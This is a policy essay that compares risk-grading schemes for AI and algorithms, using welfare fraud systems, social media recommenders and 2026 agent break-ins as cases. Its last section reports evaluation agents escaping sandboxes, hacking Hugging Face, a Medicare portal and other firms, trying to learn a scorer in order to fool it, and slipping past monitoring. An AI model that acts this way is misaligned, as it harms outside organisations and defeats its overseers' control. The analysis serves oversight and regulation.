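Michigan applied the same fraud rules with and without staff, which allows a rare comparison. The error rate was about half as high when staff took part. This suggests that removing them made the system considerably more dangerous, but the gap is not an exact measure of the effect of review, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. For instance, staff may have received the more complicated ones.

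But 44 percent of 22,589 is still more than 9,900 people whom the agency wrongly found to have committed fraud, even though staff were involved in the decisions. These cases show more directly than the Dutch scandal that severe harm can occur even when a person stands between the software and the accusation, because the link between the two is not in doubt. In the Dutch recoveries, officials did much of the damage themselves by applying a harsh rule to small errors.

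A defender of grading by agency can reply that Robodebt and MiDAS had one component of agency, which Chan and colleagues call directness of impact. Both systems had a high degree of it, because nobody needed to approve a debt or an accusation if the person did not respond. This allowed Australia to multiply its caseload without hiring more investigators, and it left people to request corrections themselves, though they often did not know they had to. On this view, the two systems confirm that risk rises when software acts by itself.

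The reply is right about scale, but scale does not make the systems agentic. Chan and colleagues distinguish increasing agency from automated decision-making, in which software makes decisions or carries out a policy without human intervention. They accept that the two can cause similar harms, but say that a more agentic system does its task without being given low-level instructions. Robodebt ran entirely on such instructions, and its designers could have predicted its answer in every case with pencil and paper. One half of the argument for grading by agency is that makers cannot foresee what a system will do, and that half does not apply to Robodebt.

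Directness does not explain the harm either. A program that sends out correct pension payments every month acts on people's bank accounts just as directly as Robodebt did. The two differ in their formula, their legal basis and the direction in which the money moves. Autonomy made Robodebt and MiDAS faster and larger and removed one chance to catch their errors, but it did not make the debts wrong.

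The scales that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel devised make the pattern easier to see:

- **Autonomy.** The Dutch model gets A.1, because it performed one task and officials did the rest. Robodebt and MiDAS get A.4, since they completed the whole process alone in certain circumstances, namely when people did not answer. A strict reader might prefer A.0, on the ground that the programs did only what their designers had dictated.
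- **Efficacy.** The Dutch model affected people only through officials. It gets E.2 if one counts only the delays and extra checks, and E.3 if one includes the debts. Robodebt and MiDAS caused substantial, lasting changes without an official in between. The matrix has no column for this, so they fall between E.3 and E.4.
- **Goal complexity and generality.** All three systems get GC.1 and G.1, the grades for one simple goal and one task. G.1 is generous to Robodebt, given how badly it performed that task.

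None of the three systems planned ahead, and only the Dutch model learned anything. A scale that weighted each dimension equally would place all three far below a coding agent. A scale that prioritized autonomy would flag Robodebt and MiDAS but not the Dutch model.

### Capability with the opposite sign

Grading by capability misses all three systems, as it misses Rotterdam's fraud score, and would be hard to extend to such cases. Frontier frameworks treat models as more dangerous the more capable they are, but Robodebt was dangerous partly because it was inaccurate. A more capable system, able to obtain fortnightly wage records and interpret them correctly, would have produced fewer false debts. Lowering the frameworks' thresholds would therefore not help, because a welfare scheme needs a minimum standard of accuracy, which a limit on ability does not provide. Greater accuracy would not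 have prevented all the harm, since a perfect detector of missing signatures would have helped the Dutch authorities ruin more families.

### The benefits tier and the definition of AI

The EU AI Act appears to handle these cases much better. Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's draft guidelines include an example that closely resembles the Dutch model, in which a system flags applications that may contain irregularities and a case handler then investigates. The system is high-risk, however capable or autonomous it is, because being flagged can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal. The Commission also includes being singled out for further inspections among the harms the category is meant to address.

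The European Commission excludes tax remission from Annex III's entry on public benefits, because it considers remission neither a benefit nor a service. A government that subsidised childcare through lower tax bills might therefore be able to run a similar fraud model outside this category, even though a wrong accusation could cost a family as much. Annex III also exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring, but not from the entry on public benefits. The difference is defensible, since people on benefits often cannot go elsewhere, but it shows how much a system's risk grade depends on the wording of each entry.

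A more serious problem is that the Act might not cover Robodebt at all. The Act's tiers, including the high-risk uses in Annex III, apply only to AI systems, which under Article 3(1) must infer from their input how to generate their output. The Dutch model qualifies because it learned its scorecard from examples. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude basic data processing that follows fixed human instructions, as well as simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow. Robodebt's calculation, which divided a year's income by 26 to get a fortnightly average, was hardly more sophisticated than that forecast.

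Robodebt would thus probably have fallen outside the Act altogether, even though its purpose, reclaiming benefits, is on the high-risk list. MiDAS is less clear, because the guidelines count some systems built on encoded rules as AI if they reason from those rules to reach a conclusion. The more natural reading is that people wrote MiDAS's rule and the computer carried it out, though a lawyer could argue that inferring fraud from a discrepancy and an unanswered letter is reasoning of this kind.

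DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a simple risk profile to help choose which students to visit at home. The profile had three characteristics: age, type of education, and distance from the parents' address. Loof cites an analysis by Algorithm Audit, which found that students with a non-European migration background were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive an unjustified visit. The officials in charge apparently did not foresee this. If they chose and weighted the characteristics by hand, the profile may not be an AI system either.

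An authority could lower its system's risk grade by replacing a model that learns with a cruder formula. Amnesty International's proposals after the Dutch scandal share part of this weakness. Amnesty asked the government to ban self-learning algorithms from public decisions that affect people's rights, which would have stopped the Dutch model but allowed Robodebt. It also demanded a compulsory human rights assessment of all algorithmic decision-making in the public sector, which would have covered both systems because it applies regardless of how the software works.

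Defenders of grading by use can fairly answer that the definition of AI is not part of their theory. A legislature could apply the same list of uses to all software, and Robodebt would then get the high grade it deserved. That would bring many ordinary spreadsheets under the Act, so lawmakers would have to keep the duties light or the list short. The high-risk duties would also still concern the system, so they would not address the Dutch policy that a family must repay everything over a missing signature, which needed no software.

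### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare model that avoided these mistakes. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes the attempt. The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications to help decide which to investigate. It considered 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier claims, and left out nationality and gender. The city chose a type of model whose scores staff could trace back to individual characteristics, which the Dutch childcare officials had been unable to do. It also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

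The first version did not use nationality, but in tests it still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reduced this gap by reweighting the training cases. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the project.

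The result weakens the case that better engineering alone can make such a model safe, since a correction that worked on old data failed on new applicants. It also supports the high-risk grade, because careful testing under real conditions revealed both problems before the model entered routine use. The fact that Smart Check did little harm therefore doesn't show that the grade was unwarranted. Ending Smart Check didn't guarantee fair treatment, since caseworkers went back to selecting applications themselves and can be biased too.

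The table grades the four systems as if the EU AI Act and the frontier frameworks had applied to them. The grades are estimates made for this comparison, and no regulator or developer has issued them.

| System | Grade by use | Grade by capability | Grade by agency | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk model | High-risk | Below every threshold | Low: A.1, E.2 to E.3, GC.1, G.1 | Severe, though mostly through the recovery policy |
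| Robodebt | High-risk purpose, but probably not an AI system | Below every threshold | Low except for autonomy and efficacy: A.4, E.3 to E.4, GC.1, G.1 | Severe: unlawful debts for about 433,000 people |
| MiDAS | High-risk purpose, but doubtful as an AI system | Below every threshold | Low except for autonomy and efficacy: A.4, E.3 to E.4, GC.1, G.1 | Severe: about 44,000 false findings of fraud |
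| Smart Check | High-risk | Below every threshold | Low: A.1, E.2, GC.1, G.1 | Limited: biased flags in a pilot that the city ended |

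## Recommender algorithms and harm at the scale of a platform

Social media recommender algorithms affect far more people than any welfare office, though no single post they choose is likely to ruin a family, as one decision by a welfare model can. Chan and colleagues note that Facebook has almost three billion users and argue that this scale justifies caution, even though the evidence of harm from social media is mixed. Recommender algorithms therefore test whether a grading scheme can account for harm that is slight or rare for each person but spread over a huge population.

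### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender first gathers candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that resemble what she has engaged with before. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts how likely she is to react to each one in various ways. Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including reposting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In the simplest design, the system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first:

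**score = Σ (weight of a reaction × predicted probability of that reaction)**

Suppose a user could see either a friend's holiday photo or an angry post about politics. The model predicts that she is more likely to like the photo and more likely to reply to the angry post. A like has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 3 | Score if a reply has weight 10 |
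|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Angry post | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 |

The angry post ranks above the photo once the weight of a reply passes 5. An engineer who raises that weight may only want more conversation, and the change doesn't affect the accuracy of the model's predictions. The weights that companies use can be lopsided. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

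Changing the weights can also have side effects that are hard to predict. In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that started conversations between people. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that the volume of political posts in users' feeds barely changed, because the update mostly filtered out non-political posts from Pages that attracted little engagement. Political posts would therefore have made up a larger share of users' feeds.

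### Facebook in Myanmar

The most serious accusation against a recommender concerns Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Myanmar considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It also criticised the company's response as slow and ineffective. The mission did not measure how much of the violence the posts had caused but called for an independent investigation of that question.

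Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta, Facebook's owner, had contributed substantially to the atrocities. Part of its evidence came from internal documents leaked by a former employee. According to one from 2020, more than 70 percent of the views of a video featuring Wirathu, a monk notorious for anti-Muslim speeches, came from Facebook automatically suggesting it to people who had been watching something else.

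That document is good evidence that the recommender spread hateful material to people who had not looked for it, but it dates from three years after the worst violence. The 2018 ranking change, which critics often blame for increasing anger on Facebook, also came too late to explain the events of August 2017.

The ranking's effects are also hard to separate from those of the rest of the service. In August 2018 Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages in Myanmar, many of them linked to the military. They had almost 12 million followers, and a chronological feed would still have shown those followers the pages' posts. Facebook also had few moderators who could read Burmese, so incitement that broke the company's own rules stayed online. The platform very probably helped people spread incitement, but nobody knows how many attacks a different ranking would have prevented.

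### Experiments on exposure

Experiments can isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm, at least on what people see. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, which were shown in random order.

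The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the comparison tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings typically vary), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's choices. The comparison tweets came from accounts the readers had chosen to follow, so those choices alone don't explain the effects.

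Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological feed overall, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what people said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, mostly because the new order removed tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Insults aimed at opponents remained about as common.

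The study covers one platform at one point in time, and ten tweets are a small sample of anyone's feed. Its findings are consistent with a controlled experiment reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), where rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together made audiences more polarised and their reading more extreme. There is fairly strong evidence that engagement-based ranking can change what people see, often for the worse.

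### Experiments on attitudes

It is less clear whether a worse feed makes people think worse of each other. Before the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on a project that UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) describes as the most comprehensive research project on social media in American democracy. In one of its experiments, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023).

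Guess and colleagues found that the change led people to spend much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or affective polarization, meaning hostility towards the other party. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, got a similar result when they reduced the number of posts from politically like-minded sources.

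These results would be reassuring if switching an algorithm off reversed its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on X (formerly Twitter) in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the researchers could observe the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

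Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, people were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching it off had no comparable effect. One reason may be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. This could also explain the earlier results at Meta, where the company's algorithm had been influencing people's choices for years before anyone turned it off.

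The finding comes from about 1,200 people who had used the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarization or party loyalty in either direction. A feed can apparently change people's views on current issues without making them dislike their opponents more.

More targeted changes do affect that dislike. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans without the company's help. A language model flagged posts that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. For a week, some participants saw fewer flagged posts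 and others saw more.

An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer of the flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 percent intervals that only just exclude zero. The flagged posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, which complicates the usual account that ranking by engagement favours hostility in particular. It may instead favour political posts in general, including hostile ones.

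The largest test so far lasted six months around the 2024 US election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, comparing the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, such as promoting constructive posts or adding news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 points out of 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the change equals roughly two and a half years of growth.

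That comparison makes a very small effect sound impressive, but the experiment may underestimate what a platform could achieve. The extension worked only on desktop computers and changed only the participants' feeds. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, politicians and other prominent posters would have a reason to write differently. Participants did report slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the alternative rankings.

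None of these experiments measured violence. Stray and colleagues asked about support for partisan violence and found no significant effect, but an experiment of this size could not rule out a rare effect. Suppose a feed led one user in 100,000 to commit a violent act over six months. A platform with 50 million users would cause 500 such acts. In a group of 9,386 people, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)⁹³⁸⁶, or about 9 percent, and researchers could not distinguish that act from violence that would have happened anyway. Results from the United States are also weak evidence about a country where the army was using the platform to prepare people for mass killing.

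### Preference shifts and the agency of recommenders

Some recommenders are trained with reinforcement learning, which makes them more agentic than simple sorting programs. The system learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward over time. Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify have deployed recommenders trained this way, and that researchers increasingly use the method to maximise long-term engagement.

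A recommender trained to maximise clicks over the long term can get more of them by changing what its users like. Suppose a woman clicks on 10 percent of posts about local news and 8 percent of posts about political scandals. A recommender trained to maximise only the next click will show her local news. But suppose each week of scandals makes her more interested in them, raising her click rate by two percentage points, up to 20 percent. At 100 posts a week, ten weeks of local news bring 100 clicks, while ten weeks of scandals bring 158. Training that rewards total clicks will favour the scandals, although she did not prefer them at the start and nobody told the system to change her taste.

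Chan and colleagues cite three studies of this incentive, including one by Evans and Kasirzadeh (2022). Carroll and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it with simulated users and looked for ways to penalise it. Krueger and colleagues (2020) showed that even a simple predictor can acquire it, depending on how its developers train it. For example, developers who repeatedly keep the best-performing version of an algorithm may end up selecting versions that made users more predictable. Nobody has established how much this happens on real platforms, and Chan and colleagues call measuring it an open problem.

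A recommender trained by reinforcement learning scores quite high on the four characteristics of agency in "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems". Its engineers set the reward but not which posts will earn it (underspecification), no person approves each feed (directness of impact), it optimises a measurable objective (goal-directedness), and it takes account of next month's clicks when choosing this week's posts (long-term planning). A recommender that predicts only the next reaction would score much lower on long-term planning but about the same on the other three.

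Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale gives a different impression. Such a recommender gets A.4 for autonomy, because it fills feeds without supervision in ordinary circumstances. Its efficacy is only E.2 or E.3, because it affects the world through people who read and react. It gets G.1 for generality because it does one task, and GC.2 for goal complexity because it pursues one goal through a sequence of actions, or GC.1 if it optimises only for the next reaction. These grades are close to Robodebt's. The schemes differ because Chan and colleagues emphasise how much a system works out for itself, while two of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions give higher grades for difficult goals and a wide range of skills.

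Some recommenders are more agentic than others, so it is too simple to call them all low-agency systems that do great harm. Someone who grades by agency could adopt Chan and colleagues' list and count recommenders as an early success for that approach. However, the best evidence of harm does not depend on the more agentic designs. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted users' immediate reactions, and ranking posts by those predictions was enough to fill feeds with angry posts. Chan and colleagues accept that many of social media's suspected harms do not involve algorithms trained to act over long periods. The added danger from reinforcement learning is plausible but still needs evidence from live platforms.

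### Parliament's dropped entry and the Digital Services Act

Grading by use could have covered recommenders. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to expand Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, to include the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend user-generated content. The final Act left this entry out. Annex III does include systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but a company that runs a feed will say its purpose is to show people interesting posts. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that a feed can shift political opinions even when that is not its stated purpose.

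Despite the omission, the platforms were still regulated under the Digital Services Act, which the EU had already adopted in 2022. The act gives extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These platforms must assess the risks that their services, including their recommenders, pose to matters such as elections, public health and the well-being of children. They must then reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

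The Commission has used these powers against designs that may be addictive. In 2024 it opened a case against TikTok over a version of its app that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's main app broke the law, because of features including endless scrolling, autoplay and its highly personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok add effective screen-time breaks and change how it recommends videos. TikTok rejected the preliminary findings. The Commission is also investigating whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children.

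The cases show an advantage of this law over Annex III. The Commission can examine how a recommender and the features around it work together, whereas a grade for the algorithm alone might miss the effect of autoplay.

User numbers are a crude way to grade risk, though. Zalando, which sells clothes, is subject to the same extra duties as Facebook and lost a court challenge to this in 2025. A fixed number can also be too high for a small country. Facebook had roughly 18 to 20 million users in Myanmar at the time of the atrocities, less than half the EU's threshold but over a third of the population. A threshold of a tenth of the population would have covered Facebook there.

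### Weights that capability tests miss

Recommenders fall outside the frontier developers' frameworks because sorting other people's posts does not help with weapons, cyberattacks or automated research. The closest match is Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A developer might test for this by asking a model to persuade someone. A recommender would show no ability on such a test because it cannot write, even though it can choose which posts a person sees from a million people trying to persuade them.

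A more sensitive test of ability would not solve the problem either. In the holiday photo example, the recommender predicted reactions equally well at both weights. The experiments by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues similarly changed which posts people saw without improving or weakening the platforms' own models. Each change altered the whole system's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, which depends on what its owners reward. Better prediction could even make matters worse if the reward is poorly chosen, since the system would more reliably find the posts that provoke each user.

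Capability still matters in one respect, because a recommender that predicted reactions no better than chance would have little power to amplify anything. Most large platforms passed that low threshold years ago.

### The number of people reached

A recommender can cause far more harm on a large platform than on a small one, even if its software, purpose and degree of agency are the same on both. If it causes one serious harm a year for every ten million users, it would cause one every 20,000 years on a forum with 500 members and 300 a year on a platform with three billion.

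A platform's reach may also raise the harm per person. Members of a small forum that favours angry posts can still read calmer ones elsewhere. But if half the country uses a platform that favours angry posts, newspapers and politicians have a reason to write them, and these posts then appear in chronological feeds as well. Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison misses this effect, because the algorithm may already have changed what people write. A bad ranking weight on a large platform also affects all its users at once, whereas a thousand small forums would probably make different mistakes.

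All three schemes can consider reach but give it little weight. Supporters of grading by use can say that the number of people affected is part of the context, and the AI Act tells the Commission to consider that number when adding uses to Annex III. Once a use is listed, however, a hiring tool for one small firm gets the same grade as one that screens millions of applicants. Parliament's dropped entry for recommender systems would have been an exception, because it borrowed the size threshold from the Digital Services Act. That would have been a sensible way to combine use and reach.

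A supporter of grading by capability might say that reach should affect the safeguards and not the grade, because a company can gain a hundred million users in a few months without changing its model. This makes sense for bioweapons, where one user may be enough for a catastrophe. It works badly for harms that add up across a population, because a model that is safe to test with a thousand people may not be safe to give to a billion. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models partly reflect this by listing market reach among the grounds for designating a model as posing systemic risk.

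It seems clearer to count an algorithm's users separately than to include them in its agency grade. Reach would fit most naturally under efficacy, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge, but the same algorithm's agency grade would then rise every time more people signed up, even though it had gained no new freedom to act.

Reach can't replace the other variables either. Billions of people rely on the clocks in their phones, so grading risk by the number of users alone would rank those clocks as more dangerous than a fraud model used on 30,000 welfare recipients. A regulator can multiply a harm by the number of users, but first has to find out what the harm is.

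The table estimates how the schemes would grade three recommenders if today's rules had applied to them.

| System | Grade by use | Grade by capability | Grade by agency | People reached | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's recommenders in Myanmar, 2017 | Outside Annex III; high-risk in Parliament's 2023 text | Below every threshold | Mixed: high on most of Chan and colleagues' characteristics, but A.4, E.2 to E.3, GC.1 to GC.2, G.1 | Roughly 18 to 20 million | Spread of incitement before and during atrocities; the ranking's share is unknown |
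| Twitter's engagement-based feed, 2023 | Outside Annex III; high-risk in Parliament's 2023 text | Below every threshold | Mixed: high on most of Chan and colleagues' characteristics, but A.4, E.2 to E.3, GC.1, G.1 | Hundreds of millions | Angrier and more hostile feeds; some shift in political opinions, none detected in polarization |
| Large platform's recommender trained by reinforcement learning | Outside Annex III; high-risk in Parliament's 2023 text | Below every threshold | High on all four of Chan and colleagues' characteristics, but A.4, E.2 to E.3, GC.2, G.1 | Up to billions | Preference shifts in simulations; not yet measured on live platforms |

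## AI agents and robotaxis as tests of the three variables

The welfare and recommender algorithms caused harm while working roughly as their owners had set them up to. In 2026, by contrast, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. The best-documented cases all involved agents that companies were training or testing, not products that customers were using.

### The 2026 break-ins

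The largest break-in was at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. They got around both barriers, gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI connected its own agents to it.

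METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of those that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for answers. In either case they gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not perform the check they were trying to evade.

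OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

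The Australian case began with a more ordinary task, researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent was doing this research on 19 June. After failing to get non-public data from a government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying the company did not notify the government until 10 September.

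These cases caused far less known harm than Robodebt, but the agents at Hugging Face gained enough control to do much more damage. A good scheme should therefore have given at least those agents a high risk grade beforehand.

### Intended purpose and the research exclusions

Grading by intended purpose would not have flagged any of the agents. Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, does not include hacking exercises or research into health spending.

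A supporter of grading by use can answer that the hacking exercises were a dangerous use, even if Annex III does not list them. Telling a model with its safeguards off to attack software resembles growing a pathogen in a laboratory, and governments regulate laboratories partly by what people do in them. This is a good answer for the OpenAI and Anthropic evaluations, but it does not work for the Medicare agent, whose assignment was ordinary enough to be a student's coursework.

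The Act might not have applied even if the companies had run these agents in the EU. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI and Anthropic meant their exercises to stay inside a simulation, so an accidental escape probably doesn't count as such a trial. The Medicare agent is a harder case because it was apparently supposed to consult real websites.

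Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and an internal research model did most of it. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so it might qualify if a company's research on its own technology counts as scientific. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would not qualify because OpenAI sells a version of it.

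These exclusions have a sensible purpose, because a start-up should not have to meet every product-safety duty before it has a product, and developers need to run tests to find dangers. But the exclusions work well only if unreleased systems cannot affect outsiders, and the agents at Hugging Face did affect them.

The duties on general-purpose models extend further into a company's internal work. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from development, as well as from sale and use. If GPT-5.6 Sol is such a model, this duty could cover OpenAI's internal tests of it. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Under recital 97, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential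 to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

These duties could therefore apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, but not to the internal model. A regulator might argue that the internal model was part of developing a later product, but would have to prove that connection, which OpenAI's description of the model does not establish.

### The legal debate on agents

Legal scholars disagree about how well the EU's existing categories suit agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* works within those categories and grades agents by their field of application. It applies other EU laws, such as those on data protection and product security, alongside the AI Act. It advises providers to list an agent's external actions, the systems it connects to, the data it moves and the people it affects.

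There is a good argument for keeping the Act's use-based categories. A recruitment agent can shut someone out of a job just as an older ranking program can, so both belong in the high-risk class. A special class for all agents would group a calendar assistant with an agent that decides who gets a loan. Yet even *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways its provider cannot trace. Agency can therefore determine whether a company may sell a system, even though the system's grade depends on its use.

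*Regulating AI Agents* is more critical. It argues that the Act is poorly suited to agents because lawmakers wrote it before agents were in wide use. Much of the paper's criticism concerns enforcement, including the Act's reliance on industry self-regulation, the way it divides responsibility for monitoring, and the limited resources of public authorities. These problems would remain even if lawmakers added agents to Annex III.

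The disagreement is partly over whether the Act's wording covers agents and whether anyone can enforce it. The break-ins exposed a gap in the Act. Adding a new high-risk use or increasing the enforcement budget would not close it, because the exclusions for research and testing would still apply. Criminal law does not reliably fill this gap. The EU's directive on attacks against information systems and the main American computer-crime statute both require intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have intended these break-ins. The victims might be able to sue for negligence, but only after the damage has occurred.

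A narrower reform would keep the risk classes and apply some duties to any internal test in which an agent could plausibly reach outside systems. The company could be required to prove that the test is properly isolated, monitor it as it runs and quickly notify anyone affected. Quick notification alone would have improved the response in Australia.

### Capability grades at the time

Capability frameworks have an advantage here because they apply to models before release. However, OpenAI does not give a cyber level for either of the two models at Hugging Face, so their grades are unclear. Neither can have been officially Critical in July, because the company named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. GPT-5.6 Sol was probably High, since OpenAI had treated an earlier model as High in February, but the internal model may not have had a grade.

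The attack had some features of the Critical level because the agents used previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure and at Hugging Face. This does not prove that either model met the threshold, which requires success against a wider range of targets.

Risk is also harder to grade when several agents work together. METR found that agents reached some milestones as a group that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing a single agent would have underestimated what the group could do. Developers who set a threshold for "a model" therefore also need to specify how many copies may work together.

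The break-in happened during a test that OpenAI was using to measure its models' capabilities and decide which safeguards they needed. A developer has to make a dangerous test safe before it knows the result. It can assume that a new model is at least as capable as the last one and isolate it accordingly, but this may still underestimate the new model.

Capability does less to explain the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic reports that Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so less capable models might have done the same. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it would not have flagged the models for hacking.

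Anthropic's internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, yet it stopped its attack while Mythos 5 continued. The difference may have been partly luck, because the internal model kept attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in the same transcript.

### Autonomy, access and missed warnings

Grading by agency would have given the clearest warning. The agents chose their own methods, ran code and worked without anyone approving each step. The four incidents at Anthropic came from runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, these agents and those at OpenAI would score about A.4 for autonomy, GC.4 for goal complexity and G.3 for generality.

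The break-ins fit both parts of the argument for grading by agency, since the developers did not foresee the agents' methods and nobody stopped the agents in time. OpenAI had chances to intervene. According to its technical report, staff investigated suspicious activity on 27 June, traced it to an earlier run of the same evaluation and decided they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

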